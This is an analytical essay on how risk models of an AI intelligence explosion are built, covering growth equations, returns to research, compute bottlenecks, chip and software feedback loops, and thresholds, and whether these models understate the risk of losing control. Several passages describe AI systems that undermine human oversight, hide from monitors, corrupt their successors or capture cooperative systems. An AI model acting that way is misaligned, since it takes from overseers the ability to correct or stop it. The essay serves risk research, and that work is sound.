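# Assumptions in Risk Models of an AI Intelligence Explosion, and How They Can Understate the Risk

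## The parts of a risk model and the meaning of underestimation

An intelligence explosion is an acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI systems themselves, that compresses years of advances into months or less. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He argued that a machine that far surpassed any human at every intellectual activity could design better machines than humans can, because designing machines is one of those activities. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

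Today's version of the idea concerns AI R&D automation, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. If AI takes over most of that work, humans may lose the means to check it. Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct or stop the AI systems that matter and cannot regain that ability. People in AI safety disagree widely about how likely this is, giving probabilities of an AI takeover from under 1% to over 99%, according to EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, an illustrated introduction to the non-profit research group's model.

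A risk model is meant to improve on trading such figures. It is an explicit set of assumptions and equations that turns inputs into a probability or size of harm, so two people who disagree about the result can trace their disagreement to an input or an equation. Explicit assumptions can still be wrong, and they can be wrong more often in one direction than the other. Whether existing models understate the risk on balance is an open question. To argue about it, people first need to be clear about what such a model contains and what "understate" could mean for an event that has never happened.

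### Why the question is current

In September 2026, twenty-two researchers, including the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, argued that governments should urgently prepare for an intelligence explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites two figures that Anthropic published about its operations. AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of R&D work that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

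The company reported these figures about itself, and the amount of code written is only weak evidence of how much research has sped up. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) had warned in March, in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, that the existing data, mostly scores on capability benchmarks, may not reflect automation in real work or show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety.

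The September paper argues that once AI systems match human experts at AI research, and if they cost about as much to run as today's systems, a single developer could have enough computing capacity to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier companies employ now. Those systems would help build better successors, which would enlarge the workforce again, and progress might speed up with every round. The paper concentrates on software improvements because a developer can put a better AI system back to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips take years to design and manufacture.

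Several frictions could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, experiments need computing power and data, some tasks may be hard to automate, and some processes take time, such as training runs of three months or more. Chan and colleagues judge from limited data that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion. They call the evidence on computing power mixed and have no direct evidence on slow processes. They conclude that there is a coherent pathway to an explosion, consistent with measurements so far, but that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level that would set one off.

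The paper describes three kinds of risk. AI capabilities could grow faster than society can steer or adapt to them, so that a new means of attack arrives before the defence against it. Humans could lose oversight of AI research, and with it control of the resulting systems, since misaligned AI systems might corrupt the development of their successors. And a company or state that suddenly gained a large lead could escape the checks that rivals, courts and legislatures now place on it. The paper's policy proposals address all three, but models that estimate the risk numerically mostly cover the loss of oversight and control. A reader who mistakes such an estimate for the total risk leaves out the other two kinds of harm, though this is not a flaw in the model.

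### Four parts

A model that estimates the probability of losing control of AI needs four parts. The growth part describes how fast AI capability rises, and the control part describes whether human oversight keeps up. A threshold sets the point at which the modeller counts the outcome as harm. A combining rule turns the uncertain inputs into one probability.

An invented example, far cruder than any model in the literature, shows how each of the four parts affects the estimate. A modeller thinks AI capability is equally likely to double every two months or every six months, which gives either six or two doublings in a year. The quality of oversight doubles every four months, or three times in the year. The modeller counts control as lost if capability finishes the year three or more doublings ahead of oversight. In the fast case, capability is exactly three doublings ahead and control is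 lost. In the slow case, oversight is ahead. The combining rule weighs the two cases equally, so the estimated risk is 50%. If oversight doubles four times in the year instead of three, the estimate falls to zero. It also falls to zero if oversight still doubles three times but the threshold is four doublings. If the original assumptions are kept but the fast case has a weight of one in five, the estimate is 20%.

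Much of the published work covers only growth. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines whether feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explores the mathematics of the most explosive kinds of growth and says that risk is not his focus. The calculation in the supplement to Chan and colleagues also covers only growth. It shows the pace of AI progress rising tenfold in about a year and a half if diminishing returns are the only bottleneck and are at the levels past data suggest. Getting from a growth rate to a probability of losing control requires assumptions about oversight, and anyone who infers low risk from slow growth has made such assumptions without noticing.

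EleutherAI's *dynamical models of ai governability* does cover control. It models a contest between AI labour that supports human oversight and AI labour that undermines it, and EleutherAI knows of no earlier quantitative treatment of that contest. The model also has a threshold and a combining rule. It deliberately leaves out how quickly AI labour grows and refers readers to the growth models for that. It measures progress along each path by the amount of AI labour in place rather than by calendar time, so a faster explosion follows the same path in less time. Since the growth models leave out control, none of these works combines all four parts.

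Thresholds deserve more suspicion than they usually get, because the choice of threshold can change a model's estimate of risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control as scenarios in which advanced AI systems come to operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". This definition is sensible but contains no number, so a modeller must supply one. EleutherAI tracks the uncooperative share, the fraction of AI labour whose behaviour undermines oversight and tends to pass that trait to successor systems, and counts a run of its model as high-risk when the share exceeds 10%. It calls this threshold somewhat arbitrary. In the run that uses EleutherAI's central estimates, the share settles at about 25%, which is high-risk with a 10% threshold but would be acceptable with a 30% threshold. About 12% of the runs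 that exceed 10% never reach 20%, so a 20% threshold would remove them from the count. An uncooperative share of 10% is also not itself a loss of control. The fraction of runs that cross the threshold is the probability, in the model's terms, of entering a dangerous region, and EleutherAI regards its equations as less informative about what happens after that.

The usual combining rule, which EleutherAI uses, is a Monte Carlo simulation. The modeller draws a value for each uncertain input from a plausible range, runs the model, repeats this many times and looks at the spread of results. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), points out that under exponential or faster growth, small uncertainties in the inputs become enormous uncertainties in the output. This problem is worse for an intelligence explosion than for most subjects, and it may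 leave the mean or median forecast of little use to anyone making a decision.

### Doubt about numbers and doubt about equations

Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the value of a number in a model. The most important example in this field is the returns to research, r, which is the number of times AI software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. Progress driven by AI labour accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Chan and colleagues report estimates for three subfields of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9 and 90% intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. The first two intervals include values both above and below 1, so they are consistent with either outcome. But r has a true value, and better data on research spending and results would help to estimate it more precisely.

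Structural uncertainty is doubt about whether the model has the right equations and variables, and better estimates of r do not reduce it. Ord's example starts from the common assumption that the rate of progress depends on the current level of capability raised to some power. Under that assumption, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinite capability at a definite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally, but it still affects what people expect of the years before that date. He then replaces the power with capability multiplied by its own logarithm. Growth is still faster than exponential, but capability never becomes infinite at any date. Measuring the power more precisely would not reveal this possibility, because the family of equations under study does not include it.

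It is much harder for a modeller to put a range around an equation that nobody has thought of than around r, and published ranges should be read with that in mind. EleutherAI's simulation, for example, varies its uncertain parameters but uses the same equations in every run, so the wide bands on its charts reflect uncertainty about the parameter values and very little of the uncertainty about the model's structure.

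### Underestimation without outcome data

People usually check whether a forecaster underestimates by comparing her forecasts with how often the events happen. If it rains on half the days for which she forecast a 30% chance, her forecasts are too low. Nobody can check forecasts of loss of control in an intelligence explosion this way, because neither the explosion nor the loss of control has happened.

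Because nobody can safely observe realised loss of control, *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) used simulated failures in contained environments instead. It tested 13 AI models in five scenarios for each of four kinds of risk, which gave 65 pairs of a predicted risk score and an observed failure rate for each kind. Such a test can show whether the score predicts which models fail in a simulation, but it cannot supply the frequency of real catastrophes needed to check a probability of 10% or 50%. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed the available evaluations and found only weak plausibility for loss-of-control scenarios, but it attributed this weakness to the immaturity of evaluation science and warned against concluding that the risk is low.

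We can only judge underestimation by comparing versions of a model. If relaxing one assumption to make it more realistic, while holding the rest fixed, raises the risk estimate, then the original assumption was pushing the estimate down. A model *systematically* understates the risk, in this sense, if its simplifications tend to lower the estimate and we can tell this from their form, before knowing the particular numbers. The new assumption has to be more realistic because anyone can raise an estimate by substituting a more pessimistic assumption, and that alone is no evidence that the first estimate was too low.

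Leaving out a route to harm is the simplest error whose direction is predictable. The *Singapore Consensus* notes that people could cause a loss of control by deliberately releasing highly agentic AI systems. Suppose a model includes only misbehaviour that slips past monitors and puts the probability at 10%. If deliberate release adds an independent 3% chance, the total is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97), or 12.7%. The added route's probability cannot be negative, so leaving it out can lower the estimate but cannot raise it.

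Ord makes a similar point about growth. In many recent models, AI improves only in efficiency, so that a given stock of computers can run more AI workers of the same quality. In reality, developers can also make the workers smarter, and would presumably choose the best mixture of the two. An extra option cannot make the best choice worse, so Ord treats efficiency-only growth as something of a lower bound. Leaving out quality improvements therefore clearly biases estimates of growth downward, but the direction of its effect on estimates of risk is less clear, since smarter AI systems might also be better at monitoring other AI systems.

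The direction of other errors can't be known in advance. The estimates of r use the number of people publishing in a field as a proxy for research labour. If researchers in neighbouring fields also contributed, and their numbers grew at a different rate, the estimate is wrong, but it could be too high or too low. Such an error is a reason to widen the range for r, but not to move it up or down.

Many assumptions also inflate the estimate. In the data behind r, computing power grew rapidly alongside software, so some of the progress credited to research may have come from larger computers. Chan and colleagues say that this biases r upward, though the same supplement notes that most estimates leave out improvements made after a system's initial training, which biases r downward. Genewein and colleagues call sustained growth towards a vertical curve a strong assumption, because frictions in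 finite systems usually bend such curves into an S long before the vertical part. EleutherAI's control model assumes that all misbehaviour reproduces itself in successor systems. EleutherAI says that this is not true today, and that the uncooperative share stays small if only a fraction of misbehaviour ever reproduces this way. The model also holds safety policy fixed, although alarming observations might well lead developers to spend more on suppression. But it also assumes that uncooperative systems hide from oversight and never attack or capture the cooperative ones, which lowers the estimate. EleutherAI says that the known shortcomings "pull in both directions".

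Whether a model understates the risk overall depends on the size of its biases as well as their direction, so counting the assumptions on each side is not enough. Suppose a model's estimate is 10%, and three assumptions each lower it by two percentage points while a fourth raises it by eight. Three of the four biases lead to underestimation, yet the corrected figure is 8%, which is below the original estimate. A critic who looked only for neglected dangers would have found the first three and reported 16%.

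Even this sum is too simple, because corrections do not generally add. In the invented model with two growth rates, raising the number of oversight doublings from three to four lowered the estimate from 50% to zero. But if capability in the fast case doubles eight times in the year instead of six, the estimate is 50% with either three or four doublings of oversight.

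## How returns to research set the speed of growth

In the invented example, the number of times AI capability doubles in a year was an assumption. Growth models estimate that number from two opposing effects. Better AI systems supply more research labour, but each further improvement takes more labour to find. Several recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 as part of his theory of "semi-endogenous" growth.

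Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research work it does with a given amount of computing power, and let L stand for research labour. Jones's equation is:

rate of change of A = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

The constant δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of discovery. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number multiplies the rate by only about 1.4, because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δ × L^λ / A^β. With a fixed number of human researchers, this growth rate falls as A rises.

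Ord sets out the step that changes this result. Suppose AI systems do all the research. Labour then equals computing power, C, multiplied by efficiency, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same computers. Replacing L with C × A gives:

rate of change of A = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

Each doubling of the software level A now doubles the research labour, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but it also makes ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. The growth rate therefore rises if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller.

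Two numbers summarise this balance. The growth exponent, p, is the power of A in the last equation, 1 + λ − β. The returns to research, r, is λ divided by β. People easily confuse them because both are above 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, but the same r can go with different values of p. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, r is 2 and p is 1.5. With λ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, r is still 2 but p is only 1.1, so growth accelerates much more gently. Ord adds to the confusion by writing r for the growth exponent.

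Researchers can estimate r, which is λ/β, without knowing λ or β. Efficiency grows at a steady rate only if L^λ rises as fast as A^β, so over a period of steady growth, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research labour. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, divides a continuous growth rate of 0.92 a year for efficiency by 0.86 a year for staff at frontier AI companies to get an r of 1.07.

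### Small errors near the threshold

An r of 1.07 is uncomfortably close to 1, because modest changes in r around 1 greatly change the speed of growth. If λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes one month, each later doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before it. With an r of 0.8, each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the last, and twenty doublings (a millionfold improvement) take about 164 months. With an r of 1, they take 20 months. With an r of 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the last, twenty doublings take about 8 months, and the twentieth takes less than four days. The equation then reaches infinite efficiency after a little over nine months. Ord doubts that anyone literally expects this kind of result.

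Values of r 0.2 to either side of the threshold therefore give 8 months and nearly 14 years, which differ by a factor of twenty. The data do not determine r to within 0.2. In addition to the estimates that Chan and colleagues report, Tadepalli lists one of 0.83 for computer chess, and his own 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52.

However, the factor of twenty assumes that λ is 1, meaning that researchers can work in parallel without any loss of efficiency. The table repeats the calculation with λ set to 0.3, a more common assumption.

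| Returns to research (r) | Twenty doublings if λ = 1 | Twenty doublings if λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 164 months | 34 months |
| 1.0 | 20 months | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 8 months | 15 months |

The gap between the slow and fast cases shrinks from a factor of twenty to a little over two. Whether growth speeds up or slows down still depends on r, but the size of this effect over the first twenty doublings depends heavily on λ. A modeller who varies r but leaves λ at 1 will exaggerate both the slowest and the fastest outcomes.

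### Davidson and Houlden's forecast

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, turn the equation into a forecast. Their simulation begins when AI can replace each human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human. They hold the company's computing power constant from then on, which they call a conservative assumption. But they also assume that nobody pauses the work to understand it, check its safety or assess legal risk, which makes the forecast faster.

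The simulation draws four inputs at random:

- The initial speed-up of software progress lies between 2 and 32, with a median of 8.
- The value of r lies between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- Software can improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten before it reaches its limits, which corresponds to 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates.
- The exponent on AI labour, which combines λ with the share of progress due to labour and not experiments, lies between 0.15 and 0.6, with a median of 0.3.

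In each run r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit, so no run goes to infinity.

In 57% of the runs, AI makes at least three years of progress within one year, and in 18% it makes at least ten. Within four months, the figures are 41% and 12%. These years are measured at the recent overall rate of progress. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that rate to growing computing power, so for software alone to produce three years of overall progress, it must make six years of progress at its own recent rate. They conclude that progress averaged over a year could easily be three times as fast as now and might be ten times as fast, but that thirty times would require a major paradigm shift.

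The model's inputs are largely guesses, and Davidson and Houlden concede most of this. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and would take at most one significant figure seriously. To reach their median r of 1.2, they begin with an estimate of 1.4, which the research organisation Epoch AI derived from computer vision. They double it to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces smarter systems, and raise it to 4 to account for improvements made after a system's initial training. They then lower it to 3 because computing power for experiments stops growing, to 1.7 because researchers no longer get the easy gains that come with each larger scale of hardware, and to 1.2 because returns will probably have worsened by 2030. With bounds at a third of the median and three times the median, that last step lowers the share of draws above the threshold for acceleration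 from 74% to 58%.

The other inputs are no more certain. For the initial speed-up, a survey of five researchers gave estimates of tenfold and 28-fold, and two other methods gave 15-fold and 21-fold. Davidson and Houlden deliberately chose a lower median. To estimate the distance to the limits, they assume that training the first fully automated researchers takes 10,000 times as much computation as a human lifetime of learning, then add rough guesses about how far AI could surpass the brain's data and learning algorithms. They single out this distance as a massive uncertainty. Erdil and Barnett, two sceptics they cite, doubt that a software-driven explosion would last for more than one factor of ten.

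Guessed inputs can still support a conclusion if it holds when the inputs change. The three-year result holds fairly well, staying between 56% and 59% when Davidson and Houlden allow for the time needed to retrain each new system, and when they let automation build up gradually. But gradual automation raises the ten-year figure from about 17% to 32%, probably because that version uses a higher r and more distant limits. A risk model that depends on the extreme cases would therefore give quite different answers depending on which version it used, even though Davidson and Houlden regard the two as broadly in agreement.

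### Whether computing power stops the loop

If AI labour multiplies while computing power stays fixed, a shortage of experiments may hold back progress. How much depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, more of one input can make up for a lack of the other, but if it is below 1, the scarce input limits the result.

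Suppose labour and computing power have equal weight, and a company multiplies its labour by 100 without buying any computers. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 2, the company's research effort rises about thirtyfold. If the elasticity is 0.5, it almost doubles, and adding more labour can never take it past double.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) works out what an explosion requires in each case. If the elasticity is above 1, λ must exceed β, which is the same as r being above 1. If it is exactly 1, as Davidson and Houlden assume, λ multiplied by labour's share of research input must exceed β. If it is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so even a high estimate of λ/β is not enough, and an explosion requires ideas to become *easier* to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, since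 a fixed number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI.

They then estimate the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They measure how the ratio of computing power to employees changed as computing power became cheaper relative to wages. When they treat raw computing power as the input, the elasticity is 2.58, which would allow an explosion. But larger AI models may need larger experiments. When the input is instead the number of experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its biggest models, the estimate is −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative value, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that additional labour achieves nothing without additional experiments.

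I would not build a forecast on either number.

Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they set it at one third of training computing power for every company and year, following a 2024 news report about OpenAI. The exact fraction does not matter, because a constant multiple drops out of the calculation. But keeping it constant also fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, the input whose effect they want to measure. They warn that the frontier estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. The more favourable estimate is also fragile, dropping from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculate the price of computing power differently. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1, although the difference is within the margin of error.

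Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite evidence that algorithms for the initial training of AI models have improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales but only 1.5-fold at small scales. If new algorithms help only on ever larger computers, progress on a fixed stock of computers eventually stalls. The best counterargument, which they also give, is that developers may have found large-scale improvements because their computers were growing, and would look for other kinds of improvement if that growth stopped. Chan and colleagues add that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, and that more research might improve those extrapolations.

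If near-frontier experiments are essential, a model that ignores this bottleneck overstates growth and so tends to overstate the risk. A model that holds computing power fixed understates growth and so tends to understate the risk, but how much also depends on whether those experiments are essential, which is unsettled. On Davidson and Houlden's assumptions, continued growth in computing power would directly add about half a year of progress to each calendar year, which is little in a run that already gains three or ten years of progress. But if labour cannot replace experiments, continued progress depends on new computers, and a model without them leaves out most of the growth.

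### Efficiency and the work that AI cannot yet do

Ord argues that efficiency-only models give something of a lower bound on growth, but this argument applies only once AI can do all the research. Tadepalli studies the period before that, when some research tasks still need humans, and finds that an efficiency-only model overstates how likely an explosion is.

In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many tasks, all of which must be done. Efficiency is the amount of work AI does per unit of computing power on the tasks it can perform, and capability is the share of tasks it can perform. If only efficiency improves, the remaining human tasks limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of computing power has to cover more tasks. An explosion therefore needs sufficient returns on both. In 200,000 random draws of the model's inputs, the efficiency condition holds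 56% of the time and the capability condition 85% of the time, but both hold in only 49% of draws. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because he chose the input ranges to span the published evidence. His model also omits the computing power needed for training and experiments.

### Whether today's loops sustain themselves

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already contributes enough to research for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computers. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the index by about 0.065 points. They also estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research input have both roughly tripled each year, so a 1% increase in research input eventually yields a 1% gain in efficiency.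 For the acceleration to sustain itself, each 0.065-point rise in the index must therefore increase research productivity by at least 1%, or about 15% per full point.

The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and the later Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain from using AI. Cunningham and colleagues therefore estimate that the actual gain is about 9% a point, compounded. At 15% a point, the total gain would have been about ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but is probably getting stronger.

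The 9% figure is probably too high. Engineers tend to overstate how much a tool helps them when they report their own productivity, and labour is only one of the inputs to research. In a test by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first, but progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run.

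The 15% threshold is no more certain. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of growth in algorithmic efficiency, including one by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that puts it at tenfold a year when all sources of improvement are counted. With that figure and the same growth in research input, the threshold falls to about 7%, so the estimated 9% would be enough. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research input is now growing much faster than threefold a year, the threshold is higher than 15%. It is reasonable to conclude that today's loop falls short, but changing one disputed input is enough to reverse that conclusion.

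Averaging over 16 points also hides any recent change. If each new point adds more to research productivity than the last, the latest systems are closer to the threshold than the 9% figure indicates. A risk model that assumes the average stays constant will then understate later growth.

### Which years to measure

When modellers extrapolate a trend, their forecast depends on the period they measure it over. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI system completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) puts the horizon's doubling time at 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days since 2019. The horizon would grow 17-fold in a year at the first rate and less than fourfold at the second.

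A short window picks up a change in the trend sooner than a long one, but its estimate is less stable because a few unusual models or a one-off advance can dominate it. METR corrected its modelling in March 2026 and cut recent models' values by up to 20%, so the 89-day doubling time may be somewhat too short. Tadepalli uses an intermediate window that begins in 2023, because developers were then starting to apply frontier systems to research. It gives a doubling time of 131 days. The 95% interval for that estimate, 107 to 161 days, lies just below the interval of 162 to 223 days for the whole period, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the speed-up.

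The time-horizon trend has more than doubled in speed, but AI's contribution to research is only one possible explanation. Cunningham and colleagues cite four- to fivefold annual growth in training computing power and two- to threefold growth in staff. Tadepalli uses an estimate that attributes only 46% of the growth in time horizons to better algorithms. On that estimate, the 131-day doubling time would become about 285 days if computing power stopped growing. The faster trend therefore does not show that AI labour has doubled the pace of AI progress, let alone that it would keep doing so.

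Using the recent 89-day trend can inflate a forecast in two ways. A modeller who extrapolates it while assuming fixed computing power still includes the growth that came from new computers. One who also adds a separate speed-up from AI researchers double-counts any help that AI has already given. Using the long trend makes the forecast too low if the faster pace lasts.

The choice of doubling time can decide the risk estimate. In the invented example, oversight doubles three times a year, and humans lose control if capability gets three doublings ahead. Suppose, for illustration, that capability grows at the same rate as METR's time horizon. At 89 days per doubling, capability gains about 1.1 doublings on oversight each year, so humans lose control after roughly two years and nine months. At 131 or 196 days per doubling, oversight stays ahead for as long as the trend lasts, and the estimated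 risk is zero.

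## Which feedback loops are counted, and how long each takes

A doubling time depends on how long one trip around the feedback loop takes and how much AI improves on each trip. A loop that doubles capability every second has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it every two seconds. Ord calls the length of a trip the generation time and argues that it needs separate attention because it determines whether growth could ever reach infinity. Generation times range from seconds, for a change to the program that gives an AI model instructions and tools, to decades, for a successor to the most advanced chip-making machines. Jones's equation contains no generation time, and the models built on it mostly cover only software.

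### Software, chip designs and chip factories

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and the techniques that developers apply after a system's initial training, and the resulting better systems continue this work. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Better chips run more and better AI researchers, which design even better chips. In the chip production loop, robots mine the materials and build and run the factories. The extra chips train AI systems that design better robots.

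Training a new leading AI system takes about three months, although improvements made after the initial training take much less time. Factories can start printing a new chip design within weeks, but the design makes little difference until many copies exist. Davidson and colleagues note that Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has doubled about every 12 months. If chip output grows at the same pace, printing as many new chips as already exist would take about a year. Better printing machines take longer, because ASML has to build them and chipmakers have to install them. Building a new factory takes years.

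Davidson and colleagues also estimate the chance that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself, and how much progress it could produce before reaching physical limits. They measure that progress in effective computing power, which counts better software as extra hardware. They call the numbers very rough and leave out human obstacles such as regulation.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance of acceleration by itself | Room for improvement |
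|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months | About 50% | About 12 factors of ten |
| Chip technology | Many months | About 65% | About 6 factors of ten |
| Chip production | Years | About 80% | About 5 factors of ten |

The slowest loop is the most likely to accelerate. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so production is less affected by ideas getting harder to find. Chip research has also been productive in the past, with about five doublings of computing power per dollar for each doubling of research input.

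### What a software-only model leaves out

Davidson and colleagues put the chance of eventual acceleration at about 90% with all three loops running, and 50% with software alone. A software-only model therefore counts many futures as having no explosion when it would only come later. In one scenario they find fairly plausible, neither software nor chip design is enough to cause acceleration. Progress starts at roughly the pace of 2020 to 2024, speeds up as robots build factories, and ends with doubling times of months or less.

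Cunningham and colleagues add up the strengths of all the feedback loops. A loop's strength is the percentage by which the rate of software improvement rises, through that loop, when software gets 1% better. If a loop has several links, its strength is the product of the strengths of those links. If the total is above 1, progress accelerates without any outside increase in people or computers. For example, if the software loops add up to 0.9 (an invented number), a software-only model forecasts that progress will fade. Including a chip loop with an invented strength of 0.2 raises the total to 1.1, so progress accelerates.

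The rule ignores delays, however. It counts a chip loop that takes years the same as a software loop that takes months, so a total of 1.1 may not help predict the next twelve months. A software-only model can be accurate for the first year of an explosion but inaccurate by the fifth. Slower loops also involve more companies and countries, which gives more people a chance to intervene. Leaving these loops out understates the speed of progress, but it understates the risk by less than it would if chip factories responded as fast as software.

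Higher economic output can also create a feedback loop by increasing spending on further research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this effect. In the paper's simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors produce a singularity within six years. A singularity here means that the modelled quantity reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord's argument about generation time is a reason not to expect one.

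### Why infinite growth needs vanishing delays

In a continuous equation, each improvement starts to help with research the instant someone finds it, so gains compound continuously. Real feedback happens in steps. Ord gives the example of a microphone 30 metres from a loudspeaker. Sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. Treating such short steps as continuous introduces little error, but steps in AI development can take months or years.

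Suppose that every trip around the loop takes the same time and adds the square of current capability. From a starting value of 2, capability rises to 6, then 42, then 1,806, and to about 3.3 million after four trips. The continuous version of this rule reaches infinity halfway through the first trip, but the stepwise version never does, because only finitely many trips fit into any period and each adds a finite amount. This holds for every growth rule, however steep, even when trip times vary, provided that they never fall below some minimum above zero.

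To reach infinity, the loop must complete infinitely many trips in a finite time. Generation times of 1 year, 6 months, 3 months and so on allow this, because they add up to 2 years. Times of 1 year, half a year, a third of a year and a quarter of a year also shrink towards zero, but too slowly: with enough trips, their sum passes any number of years. Ord proves that, when capability grows in such steps, it reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

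- The sum of all the generation times is finite.
- Capability grows without bound as the number of trips increases.

Exceeding one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other. Ord illustrates this with two extreme loops, both starting with capability A = 1. In the steep loop, the nth trip takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. In the gentle loop, the nth trip takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 years, and adds only 1/n to A. After four trips, which take just over two years, capability is a number with more than 600 digits in the steep loop and about 3 in the gentle one. Yet only the gentle loop has a singularity, which arrives after about a century. The lack of a singularity would not make the steep loop preferable to anyone worried about losing control.

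Growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. In continuous equations, this requires an unusual formula, such as Ord's version with a logarithm, but Ord argues that it is the normal case when growth happens in steps. For example, if capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, it is growing faster than any exponential but need not become infinite.

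The theorem is mathematically sound, so the dispute is about how short generation times could become. Ord thinks it very unlikely that they can approach zero. The loops that take seconds change only a small part of an AI system, and an AI agent that keeps rewriting its own instructions and tools would soon stop improving if its underlying model never changed. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, adds that some research steps have to happen in order. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of finding, making and testing changes. Extra computers let researchers run more experiments at once but do not shorten any one of them.

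Trammell still thinks an explosion is possible, because better tools can let more researchers work usefully at once. The outcome depends on how quickly those tools improve. If they keep up with the growth in AI labour, the usual forecasts hold. If they improve more slowly than AI labour grows but faster than the technology itself improves, an explosion still happens, but later. If they improve just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without starting an acceleration. Researchers have barely studied which case applies.

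Delays could also become shorter than they are today. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill think effective computing power could conceivably come to double about every day, compared with every three months recently, because developers could make and test some improvements within a day. They present this as a theoretical limit, not a forecast. A model that fixes the delay at three months because training now takes that long will understate growth if AI systems shorten the delay.

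### Solomonoff's doublings with a minimum delay

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described an explosion driven by shrinking delays. Suppose computing speeds double in two years, and AI researchers running on those computers do all the work behind the next doubling. They now think twice as fast, so it takes them one year. The doubling after that takes six months, then three months, and so on. These times add up to four years, at which point computing speed reaches infinity. Solomonoff's example leaves out the growing amounts of labour and capital that chipmakers have needed to keep speeds doubling. The example is useful because each trip around the feedback loop brings exactly one doubling, which makes the effect of a minimum delay easy to calculate.

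If no doubling can take less than three months, the first four doublings still finish at years 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75, and then one follows every three months. Treating computing speed as a stand-in for capability, capability is 32 times its starting level at year 4 and 512 times at year 5. It no longer becomes infinite, but it grows sixteenfold in the fifth year. If a government took that year to pass a law, the systems in use when the law took effect would be sixteen times as capable as those in use when work on it began.

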